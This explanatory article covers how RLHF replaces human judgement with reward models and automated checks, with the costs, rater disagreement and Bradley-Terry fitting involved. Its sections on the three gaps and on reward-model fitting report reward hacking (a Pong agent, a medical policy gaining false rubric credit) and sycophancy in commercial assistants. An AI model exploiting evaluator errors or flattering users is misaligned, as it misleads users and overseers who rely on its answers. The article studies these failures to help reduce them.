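# Replacing human evaluation with automated reward signals in AI training

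## What a reward signal is and why people cannot supply it directly

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Much of post-training relies on reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model produces an output, receives a number rating it, and changes so that highly rated outputs become more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy and the number the reward signal.

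In chess, the rules determine the result of each game, and that result can serve as the reward. No such rules exist for a question about chest pain or a request for a wedding speech, so the obvious source of a reward is a person who reads the output and judges it. But one training run generates far more outputs than people can read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and use another model, an automated evaluator, to judge the rest. The model being trained then learns what people wanted only to the extent that the evaluator has captured it.

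### The training loop

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that most later work starts from, which OpenAI used to train a set of models called InstructGPT.

The team fine-tuned GPT-3, a pretrained model, on about 13,000 prompts, many with example answers by hired labellers, so that it learned to answer them. Models at this stage then wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. For each pair of answers, training pushes the number for the one people preferred above the number for the other. In the last step, the policy answered prompts from a set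 of about 31,000 with no human labels, the reward model scored each answer as a whole, and reinforcement learning shifted the policy towards high-scoring answers.

Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs, fitting a new reward model and training again. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

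The loop also needs something to stop the policy from changing too much. The reward model is reliable, at best, on outputs like those that people compared, and a policy that wanders far from its starting point will produce other kinds. So the usual objective subtracts a penalty for distance:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To estimate it, one samples answers from the trained policy, subtracts the starting model's log probability for each answer from the policy's, and averages the differences. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and identical models have a divergence of zero. For example, a starting model might answer a health question cautiously nine times in ten and confidently one time in ten. If training reverses those proportions and changes nothing else, the divergence is 0.9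 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats.

The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the exact policy that maximises this objective. The policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the policy makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. The same multiplier applies whether the extra point reflects a better answer or an error in the reward model.

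According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty. Many recent runs that train models to reason through mathematics and code have dropped it, partly because their rewards are harder to exploit.

Developers can use a reward signal in several ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which InstructGPT used, limits the size of each update and trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, so that the policy learns from the difference between the actual and expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead estimates the expected reward by sampling several answers to the same prompt. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on compared pairs of outputs, with no separate reward model. Best-of-n leaves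 the policy unchanged, samples n outputs and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest.

### The arithmetic of volume

A training run of 500 steps, in which the policy generates 16 answers to each of 128 prompts per step, produces 500 × 128 × 16 = 1,024,000 answers. If reading and judging each answer properly takes five minutes, one person would need about 85,000 hours to judge them all, or more than forty years of full-time work.

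People also cannot do the judging in advance or save it for the end, because each step changes the policy and the next step needs answers from the changed policy. A single step produces 2,048 answers, which would take one person about 170 hours to judge, and the next step cannot begin until that is finished. A hundred people working in parallel would still delay each step by 1.7 hours. At thirty seconds an answer, one person would still need 17 hours per step.

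These round numbers are close to real practice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 12,519 medical prompts. The model went through the set five times and produced 16 answers per prompt each time, for a total of just over a million answers. The run took about a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. At five minutes an answer, some 2,300 people would have had to judge day and night to keep pace. The team also repeated the training with other evaluators, another subject and larger models, and each repetition produced new answers that would have needed judging too.

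In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. They called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" because an agent may need thousands of hours of play. Instead, they showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and the agent trained on the network's predictions while people continued to make new comparisons. People took three to five seconds over a typical comparison and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which nobody had a ready formula for rewarding.

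Researchers soon applied the method to text, first for narrow tasks such as summarising. InstructGPT then applied it to all kinds of requests that customers sent to OpenAI. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI announced ChatGPT later in 2022 and said it had trained the model with the same methods, apart from small changes to the data collection.

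### Rewards that a program can compute

For some tasks, a program can check the outputs, so developers need neither people nor a model to judge them. The program can compare the policy's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the policy's code against a set of tests. Rewards based on such checks are called verifiable rewards. Lambert dates the name to his team's work on the Tülu 3 model in autumn 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with its R1 model a few months later. Repeating such a check costs almost nothing, so developers can run it on every output and train the policy on the same problems hundreds of times.

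An automated check usually covers the final answer and ignores the explanation, and a test suite covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. Most of what people ask of an assistant has no such check. A program can confirm that a wedding speech stays under 400 words, but it can't tell whether the speech is funny. In the InstructGPT data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Those shares date from before ChatGPT, but open-ended requests are still hard to check with a program.

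A program can mark a multiple-choice medical exam question against an answer key, but a worried person's question has no such key. A good reply has to be accurate, relevant and safe, and it has to cover the important points and make them easy to find. Mahmoud and colleagues say this is why developers in medicine and science use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model marks as met or not met. R1 is best known for verifiable rewards, but its final training stage combined them with reward models for general preferences. Developers therefore still use automated evaluators alongside programs that check answers.

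### Three gaps between the reward and what people want

A user might write that they have felt tightness in the chest since yesterday and ask whether it is a pulled muscle. One answer says firmly that it is and recommends rest. Another says that a pulled muscle is possible, that nobody can rule out a heart problem from a description, and that certain symptoms call for an ambulance. A developer wants the second answer, but raters without medical training may well choose the first because it is short and sounds sure.

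The labelling gap is the difference between people's recorded judgements and what is wanted. Here it appears as soon as the raters make their choice, before any evaluator exists. Lambert warns that preference data can give too much weight to sounding confident or supportive and too little to being accurate. Ouyang and colleagues note that their labellers could also misread what the user wanted, because they had not written the prompts. Their instructions also created a gap, because they asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

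The prediction gap is the difference between an automated evaluator's verdicts and people's verdicts on a fixed set of outputs. For example, a reward model tested on a thousand pairs of health answers that raters have already compared will disagree with the raters on some of them. It may have learned that raters prefer a confident tone, but not that they reject an answer with an obviously absurd dose. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups and found that reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of held-out labellers 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models were wrong about a labeller slightly more often than another labeller would have been. It is hard to say how much of that error comes from the models and how much from disagreement among labellers.

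The optimisation gap is the further difference that appears once a policy is trained to score well with the evaluator. During training, the policy produces many different answers to the question about chest pain, and those that score well become more likely. If the reward model overrates a confident tone, the policy may drift towards answers that quote invented statistics and never mention a doctor. Raters would reject such answers at once, but the pairs they compared included none, so the reward model could not learn to score them low. Its accuracy on the original thousand pairs stays the same, so checking that accuracy again would not reveal the problem.

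Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of improving its output. The term does not imply intent, since training reinforces whatever scores well. Christiano and colleagues saw an early case in the video game Pong. When they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training and never updated the reward predictor, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely. This happened even though the labels were correct, since the comparisons came from the game's true score and not from human raters.

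Mahmoud and colleagues measured the same effect in their medical run, using three stronger language models as a reference. On answers from the untrained policy, the cheaper of their two evaluators agreed with the majority of the three on about 83% of rubric criteria. Among criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, all three reference models rejected 39% of the credits early in training and 65% by the end. The 83% and the 65% describe different sets of criteria, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, but a test on the untrained policy's answers could not have shown the rise during training. Studies commonly use models as the reference because measuring an optimisation gap requires fresh judgements of the trained policy's outputs, and asking people for them runs into the same shortage of time.

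Closing one of these gaps does not close the others. If a developer replaces the raters with cardiologists, the labels will be better, but a reward model can still mispredict the cardiologists' judgments, and a policy can still learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. A perfect predictor of the original raters' choices would favor the falsely reassuring answer whenever they would, so training against it would teach the policy false reassurance more reliably than training against a poor predictor.

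A second medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, which used a written rubric instead of recorded human choices, supports this. Its evaluator was more accurate, agreeing with the reference models on about 92% of criteria, and the share of wrongly credited criteria no longer rose. When the reference models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%, and marked the trained one down for factual errors and padding. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on what an answer should contain and very little was on what it should avoid, and a more accurate evaluator could not have fixed this.

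## Collecting human judgements: what they cost and how far they agree

A developer who collects human judgements has to decide who will judge, what each person will record and how many people will judge each item. These decisions determine how much a label costs and affect how often a second person would give the same one.

### Who judges, and what they record

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compares three well-known human preference datasets whose judges were recruited differently. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowd workers to pick the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is an open website where users vote between answers to their own questions. For Community Alignment, annotators were recruited in five countries to capture differing values.

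Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful, but they have to guess what a stranger wanted. Users know what they wanted, but a developer who relies on volunteers can't choose who votes or what they ask. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) combined the two approaches by paying people to judge answers to their own questions. It recruited them on Prolific, a paid research platform, had them extract recent questions from their ChatGPT histories, and asked which of two new answers they would rather receive.

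Neither group can reliably tell whether a proof holds or a drug dose is safe. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset built jointly by people and language models, reports that the models were more reliable than the human annotators on mathematics and coding, because few annotators are expert in every area of these subjects. A developer who wants human judgement on such questions has to hire specialists.

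The simplest way to collect a judgement is to ask which answer is better. This needs no scale, but the label leaves out the reason and often the size of the difference. A rating holds more information. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, which allows comparisons across prompts as long as everyone uses the scale in the same way. Even the same person can be inconsistent, and may choose A over B but then give B the higher score. Psychologists have known about this reversal since 1971, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses it.

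Rubrics split one large judgement into many small ones, and most of their cost comes from having an expert write the criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, 182 vetted professionals wrote the conversations, and the rubrics contain 19,356 criteria. Once written, a rubric can be used to grade any answer to its prompt, including answers from models built later.

Using one judge per item is cheapest, but it doesn't show whether anyone else would agree. A second judge can reveal disagreement, and a third can break a tie. HelpSteer2 used three to five people per pair. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with physicians' criteria, has a median of two physicians per mark.

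### What the market charges

In early December 2026 the median advertised wage for this work was $50 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which covers 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. Rates vary widely. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article, reports $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and an average of $111 at Mercor, an American company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors. In October, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys and $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

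Credentials explain only part of the variation in pay. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that, for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $24 an hour on one platform and $300 on another. Workers can receive much less than advertised. Dagens PS cites data labellers on LinkedIn who describe pay of about €3 an hour, and workers who took unpaid tests that led to no job.

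The financial data firm PitchBook valued the market at $17 billion or more in February 2026, according to Gold's CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. Mercor was then paying its experts over $1 million a day. By September it claimed on its website to pay over $4 million a day, which at $111 an hour buys about 36,000 hours of work. Its chief executive said that developers wanted three to four times as much as the company could supply. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claimed a network of more than five million experts. Two months earlier he had put it at over 100,000, so the two figures can hardly be counts of the same thing, and neither shows how many people work in a given week.

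Judging the million answers from the training run described earlier, at five minutes each, would cost about $9.25 million at Mercor's average rate and occupy all of the company's experts for more than two days. At the $14 an hour that the Prolific study paid, it would cost about $1.2 million.

### Where the money goes

Expertise is the most visible expense. A five-minute judgement costs $1.17 at the Prolific rate and $9.25 at Mercor's average.

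Time per item can matter as much. The Prolific task took about half an hour, so each participant earned about $7. The researchers kept the work of 87 people, which yielded 821 usable judgements at roughly 75 cents each before platform fees. Expert rubrics take far longer. *ProfBench* (2025) covers only 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, but they required 7,347 human marks, about 92 per task. *ProfBench* says that such datasets stay small because the tasks are time-consuming and suitable professionals are hard to recruit.

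Repeated labels multiply the cost, and quality control adds more. The Prolific researchers discarded 151 of their 972 main judgements because of failed attention checks and other irregularities, which raised the price of each remaining judgement by 18%. Mercor interviews applicants by video and makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI. A company spokeswoman told Mint that some contractors had done so (*Job seekers find a new source of income*). When this happens, the developer pays an expert's wage for a language model's judgement and records it as human.

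Careful labelling also takes calendar time, so a training run that depends on it has to be delayed or go on without the labels. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had physicians write rubrics for a medical benchmark of 1,536 items. A software agent then audited every criterion against the medical sources. Physicians reviewed the findings, and the agent audited each revised rubric again until it passed.

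Labels also become less useful as the policy changes, because a comparison between two older answers reveals little about the kinds of answer the policy has since learned to give. Christiano's Pong agent went wrong in this way when its comparisons all came from the start of training. A rubric lasts longer because it is tied to the prompt, but its author may not have foreseen the faults of a later policy. Prompts can also become too easy as models improve. Dagens PS describes a mathematician, Bogdan Grechuk, who writes problems that he expects no model to solve for two years and then sees the latest ChatGPT answer them in half an hour.

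### How often people agree

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two larger datasets in which several people had judged every pair. In MultiPref, which had four judges per pair, judges preferred opposite answers on 39% of pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs where every preference was slight. In HelpSteer2 the figure was 24%. These percentages are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's, because four judges have more chances to disagree than two.

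Researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. A weighted version, for ratings on a scale, counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, so agreement in both was well above chance but far from perfect.

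Experts with rubrics do not necessarily agree more closely. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians and found disagreement on 22.5% of cases. The physicians agreed on the other 77.5%, but they marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. These figures imply a kappa of a little under 0.4, about the same as HelpSteer2's.

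Zhao and colleagues got much higher agreement. They compared each of three physicians with a reference based on the other two, with a fourth settling disputes, and found 92.3% agreement and a mean kappa of 0.81 over 1,296 marks. This comparison is lenient because a settled verdict contains fewer mistakes than a single colleague's. But the criteria were also narrower, and those that made a medical claim were tied to a passage in a source. When the physicians judged whether an answer applied the evidence correctly to a particular patient, individual kappas fell to between 0.48 and 0.69.

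Agreement was lowest on broad rating scales in *MATRI* (2026), an evaluation of a maternal health assistant. Experts rated 59 answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.45 for correctness and 0.14 for quality of communication. The sample is small, but one would expect people to agree more on whether a statement is true than on whether it is well expressed.

### Carelessness, ambiguity and taste

Low agreement can mean the raters were careless, the question was unclear, or people want different things. Only carelessness is noise in the ordinary sense. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn.

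Asking the same person twice is the most direct test of whether a judgement is stable. In the Prolific study, ten people came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. These numbers are rough because only ten people took part, but they suggest that a good part of the disagreement between two raters would also appear if one rater judged the same answers twice.

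Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which the user and the model say hello, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Of 44 repeats of identical items whose ratings differed by at least 15 points, the researchers attributed 57% to the rater having no real preference, 32% to a preference formed on the spot, and only 9% to misreading or confusion about the task. The researchers assigned these categories from their own reading of each case, but the categories do explain why attention checks catch so little, since a conscientious rater with no view on a greeting still has to enter a number.

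In HealthBench, dropping the votes of the seven most erratic physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks. About 82% was specific to particular cases, and it combines physicians' differing views of a case with inconsistency in their marking. The two cannot be separated because no physician marked the same case twice.

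Ambiguity is easier to reduce. The odds that physicians disagreed were more than two and a half times as high when a HealthBench conversation lacked context or was badly phrased. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should acknowledge it. Supplying the missing facts would remove some disagreement, but Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing information explains only about 3% of it.

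Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and assigned each one or more causes. Unclear requests contributed to about a fifth of the pairs. One request was to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as a database, while the other showed a command prompt and waited for input, and both are fair readings. Differences in length were a more common cause, contributing to 38% of disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and no instruction to raters can establish which length a person should prefer. Errors in the answers, which some raters missed or minded less than others, contributed to 14% of disputed pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

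Some disputes concern values. Raters in MultiPref disagreed over whether a model should explain how to physically discipline a pet, and over how it should word a refusal. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each rater may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the difference. Mercor ran into the same difficulty when it hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to write rubrics for humour. Foody told CNN that the company needed experts who knew how humour differs from place to place.

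### The noise ceiling

If labels are sometimes wrong, even a perfect evaluator will sometimes disagree with them. Suppose that every pair has one better answer, and that each rater picks it with the same probability p and errs independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree 75% of the time,

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75

which gives p ≈ 0.85. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

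p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.94

Five raters would bring accuracy to about 97.5%. Going from one rater to three triples the cost of a label and removes more than half of the errors, and adding two more raters removes a little over half of those that remain.

An evaluator that always picked the better answer would match a single rater only 85% of the time, and a majority of three raters 94% of the time. These are the noise ceilings for the two kinds of label. An evaluator that was right 90% of the time would match a single rater on about 78% of pairs (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15), so a test against single raters understates its accuracy.

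All of this assumes that each question has one right answer and that raters err independently. Suppose that on a fifth of pairs the worse answer has some feature that misleads everyone, such as a confident tone, so that each rater picks it 85% of the time. On the other pairs the raters behave as before. Two raters still agree on 75% of pairs, because agreement does not depend on whether the popular answer is right. But a single rater is right only 71% of the time and a majority of three about 77%, and adding more raters can't raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. A perfect evaluator would match a single rater on 71% of pairs, while one that had learned to be misled in the same way as the raters would match on 85% and so look much better.

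The calculation means something different when raters disagree because their preferences differ, not because some of them make mistakes. If 85% of people prefer detailed answers, 15% prefer brief ones, and nobody makes a mistake, two people picked at random again agree about 75% of the time, and a majority of three sides with the larger group 94% of the time. In the first example, 94% was how often the label was correct, but here it is how often the smaller group is outvoted. With enough raters voting on each label, the smaller group's preference almost never appears in the final data.

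*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined datasets with repeated human ratings and found that the scores often formed separate clusters or opposing camps instead of varying slightly around an average. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. A developer may still decide to follow the majority, but that is a choice about whom the model should serve, and the developer can't derive it from the agreement rate.

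### Errors that more raters leave in place

Adding raters cancels out only errors that point in different directions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which checking their agreement will not reveal. A communications specialist who worked for one of the expert platforms described such conditions to bianet, a Turkish news site. The client sharply cut the time allowed per task, the platform withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and the rubrics kept changing. This is a single anonymous account, but a time limit like that pushes everyone on a project towards quick judgements.

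Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar leaning in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link may be partly arithmetical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

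Length is a long-standing example. People differ in how much detail they want, but Zhang and colleagues note earlier findings that preference data as a whole tend to favour longer answers. Rubrics do not remove the effect, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same medical cases, both models' scores rose with length. Some of those extra points were no doubt deserved, but a rubric that mostly lists things to include cannot show how many.

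A confident tone probably affects raters in a similar way. A rater who cannot check a claim has to judge it mostly by how it sounds, and a capable model can learn to exploit that. If three raters without medical training all choose the reassuring answer about chest pain, their agreement makes the label look more trustworthy, even though none of them could check the answer.

Researchers have studied agreement with the user the most. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues showed that several commercial assistants were sycophantic, meaning that they favoured the user's existing beliefs over the truth. They also found that, in existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* recounts. Many researchers thought this preference explained much of the models' sycophancy.

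Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, later used a language model to grade how far each answer in the three preference datasets validated the user's claims. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Grading with two other models gave differences in the same direction.

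Annotators' preference for validating answers matters most when the user is wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's crowd workers by 3.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less validating answer by 2.3 points. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the annotators alone. Still, collecting more votes per pair from the same Arena users would have measured their preference more precisely without removing it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that pressure to agree is not concentrated on the claims that most need correcting.

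## Training a reward model on human comparisons

To train a reward model, developers gather prompts, sample two or more answers to each, and record which answer people prefer. They then replace the last layer of an existing language model. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and, for each token, computes a list of several thousand numbers that depends on all the text so far. The original last layer normally turns this list into a probability for every possible next token. The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Developers feed in the prompt and answer together, and the sum at the answer's final token is the score. The new weights start out arbitrary, so the scores are meaningless until developers fit the model to the comparisons.

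Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) give NVIDIA's complete recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They used 82,000 pairs, including about 10,000 from HelpSteer2, 36,000 from its successor HelpSteer3, and others they generated themselves. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters, and went through the pairs once in batches of 256, for a total of about 320 updates. Longer training gave worse results. Lambert likewise describes a single pass as the most common practice, because reward models overfit easily. Such short training mostly teaches the model which of the features it already represents go with being preferred, and can't teach it much about a subject such as medicine.

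### The Bradley-Terry model

To connect scores with choices, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap widens. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model in which each answer's quality is uncertain and the answer whose quality turns out higher wins. This model reduces to Bradley-Terry under particular assumptions about that uncertainty.

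The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a reward model scores the cautious answer about chest pain at 2.3 and the reassuring one at 1.2. The difference of 1.1 predicts that raters will choose the cautious answer 75% of the time. If the rater chose the cautious answer, the loss is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. If the rater chose the reassuring one, it is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. A pair whose label the model already predicts with near certainty therefore has almost no effect on the weights.

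Suppose that 100 people judge this pair and 75 choose the cautious answer. Their 75 pushes of 0.25 balance the other raters' 25 pushes of 0.75, so the gap stays at 1.1. A gap of 3 would fit the majority's labels better, but it would raise the average loss from 0.56 to 0.80, because the model would assign about 95% probability to the cautious answer and be wrong a quarter of the time.

### What the score means

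The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other, so a gap of 1.1 means odds of about three to one. A single score has no such meaning, because adding 100 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a wedding speech that scores 4 is not necessarily better than an answer about chest pain that scores 2, since nobody compared the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls a reward model a proxy rather than "an absolute measurement device".

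Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores usually doesn't affect reinforcement learning. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels, and under the KL penalty it cancels when the policy's probabilities are rescaled. The constant causes problems when a developer applies one cut-off to all prompts, for instance by keeping every answer that scores above 3.

The gap between two answers' scores also mixes how much better raters think one answer is with how many of them think so. Odds of three to one might mean that every rater slightly prefers the cautious answer and picks it three times out of four, or that three quarters of raters firmly prefer it and one quarter firmly prefer the other. A standard reward model isn't given data on who made each choice, so it can't distinguish these cases. If 85% of people prefer detailed answers, the detailed answer scores 1.73 higher,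 and the policy learns to give detailed answers to everyone.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula and notes that real data often violate them. One assumption is that preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A group's majority preferences can violate this even when each member's preferences are transitive. If three raters rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score, as if the raters had no preferences.

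### Why a reward model can be steadier than its raters

The Prolific study found that people often change their choice when they repeat a comparison, but a fitted reward model always gives a particular answer the same score. It also scores each answer separately, so the order in which answers are presented doesn't affect their scores.

Fitting also averages out random errors across similar pairs. Suppose raters would prefer one kind of answer 85% of the time, but carelessness flips 30% of their labels at random. That kind of answer then wins 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 15% = 64% of recorded comparisons. The best-fitting reward gap shrinks from 1.73 to 0.58 but keeps the right sign, and more comparisons of similar pairs add evidence for it. Although any one label has a 36% chance of favouring the less popular kind, a model fitted to thousands of such labels could rank the more popular kind first almost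 every time.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this by flipping labels in four public preference datasets and training four kinds of reward model on each. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, and more than 90% in 13 of the 16 cases. The researchers call the datasets extremely noise invariant, which slightly overstates the result. Guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so a model that falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the calculation above would suggest. For one dataset, the average gap between predicted and actual preference rates fell from 0.18 to 0.09, which suggests that the models trained on unaltered labels had been overconfident.

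Rater errors that lean the same way do not average out. If raters slightly favour longer answers across thousands of pairs, the reward model will reliably learn that preference, because using any feature that predicts the raters' choices lowers the loss, whether or not it was their reason for choosing. Length and tone are also easy for a network to detect, while recognising a wrong drug dose takes knowledge that the base model may not have.

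In *RM-Bench*, for example, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) took a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, which a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66. In their wider test, a leading reward model at the time chose the correct answer in only 46.6% of cases, worse than guessing, when the wrong answer was longer or more elaborately formatted.

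Larger reward models seem less vulnerable to this. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy against a 7-billion-parameter reward model, its scores rose largely because its answers got longer. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model fitted with the same method.

### Choosing the base model and the pairs

Wang and colleagues compared several base models on RewardBench, a public set of prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. Accuracy rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion, but it also depended on the kind of model. Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length, reached only 46.4% in its reasoning mode and 91.7% with reasoning switched off, while the older Qwen2.5 model of the same size reached 93.2%. The team suspects that Qwen3's training had concentrated on mathematics and code. The result below 50% probably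 reflects a poor match between the reasoning mode and the preference data more than a lack of ability. A 72-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 15 million preference pairs led early in training but ended about a point behind the ordinary 72-billion-parameter model.

Developers must also choose which models write the answers. If a stronger model usually writes the better answer in each pair, the reward model can learn to recognise that model's style and ignore the content. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues created pairs in which the stronger model wrote the worse answer. They had it answer a slightly altered version of the prompt, so its answer was fluent but did not address the original prompt. Asking it to make subtle mistakes did not work.

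Answers from the current policy are useful to label because they resemble those the reward model will soon have to score. But the policy keeps changing, and each new batch of answers needs new labels. It also helps if the prompts used in reinforcement learning resemble those in the preference data. Wang and colleagues found that training on unlike prompts often became unstable or collapsed, so they reused prompts that the reward model had been trained on.

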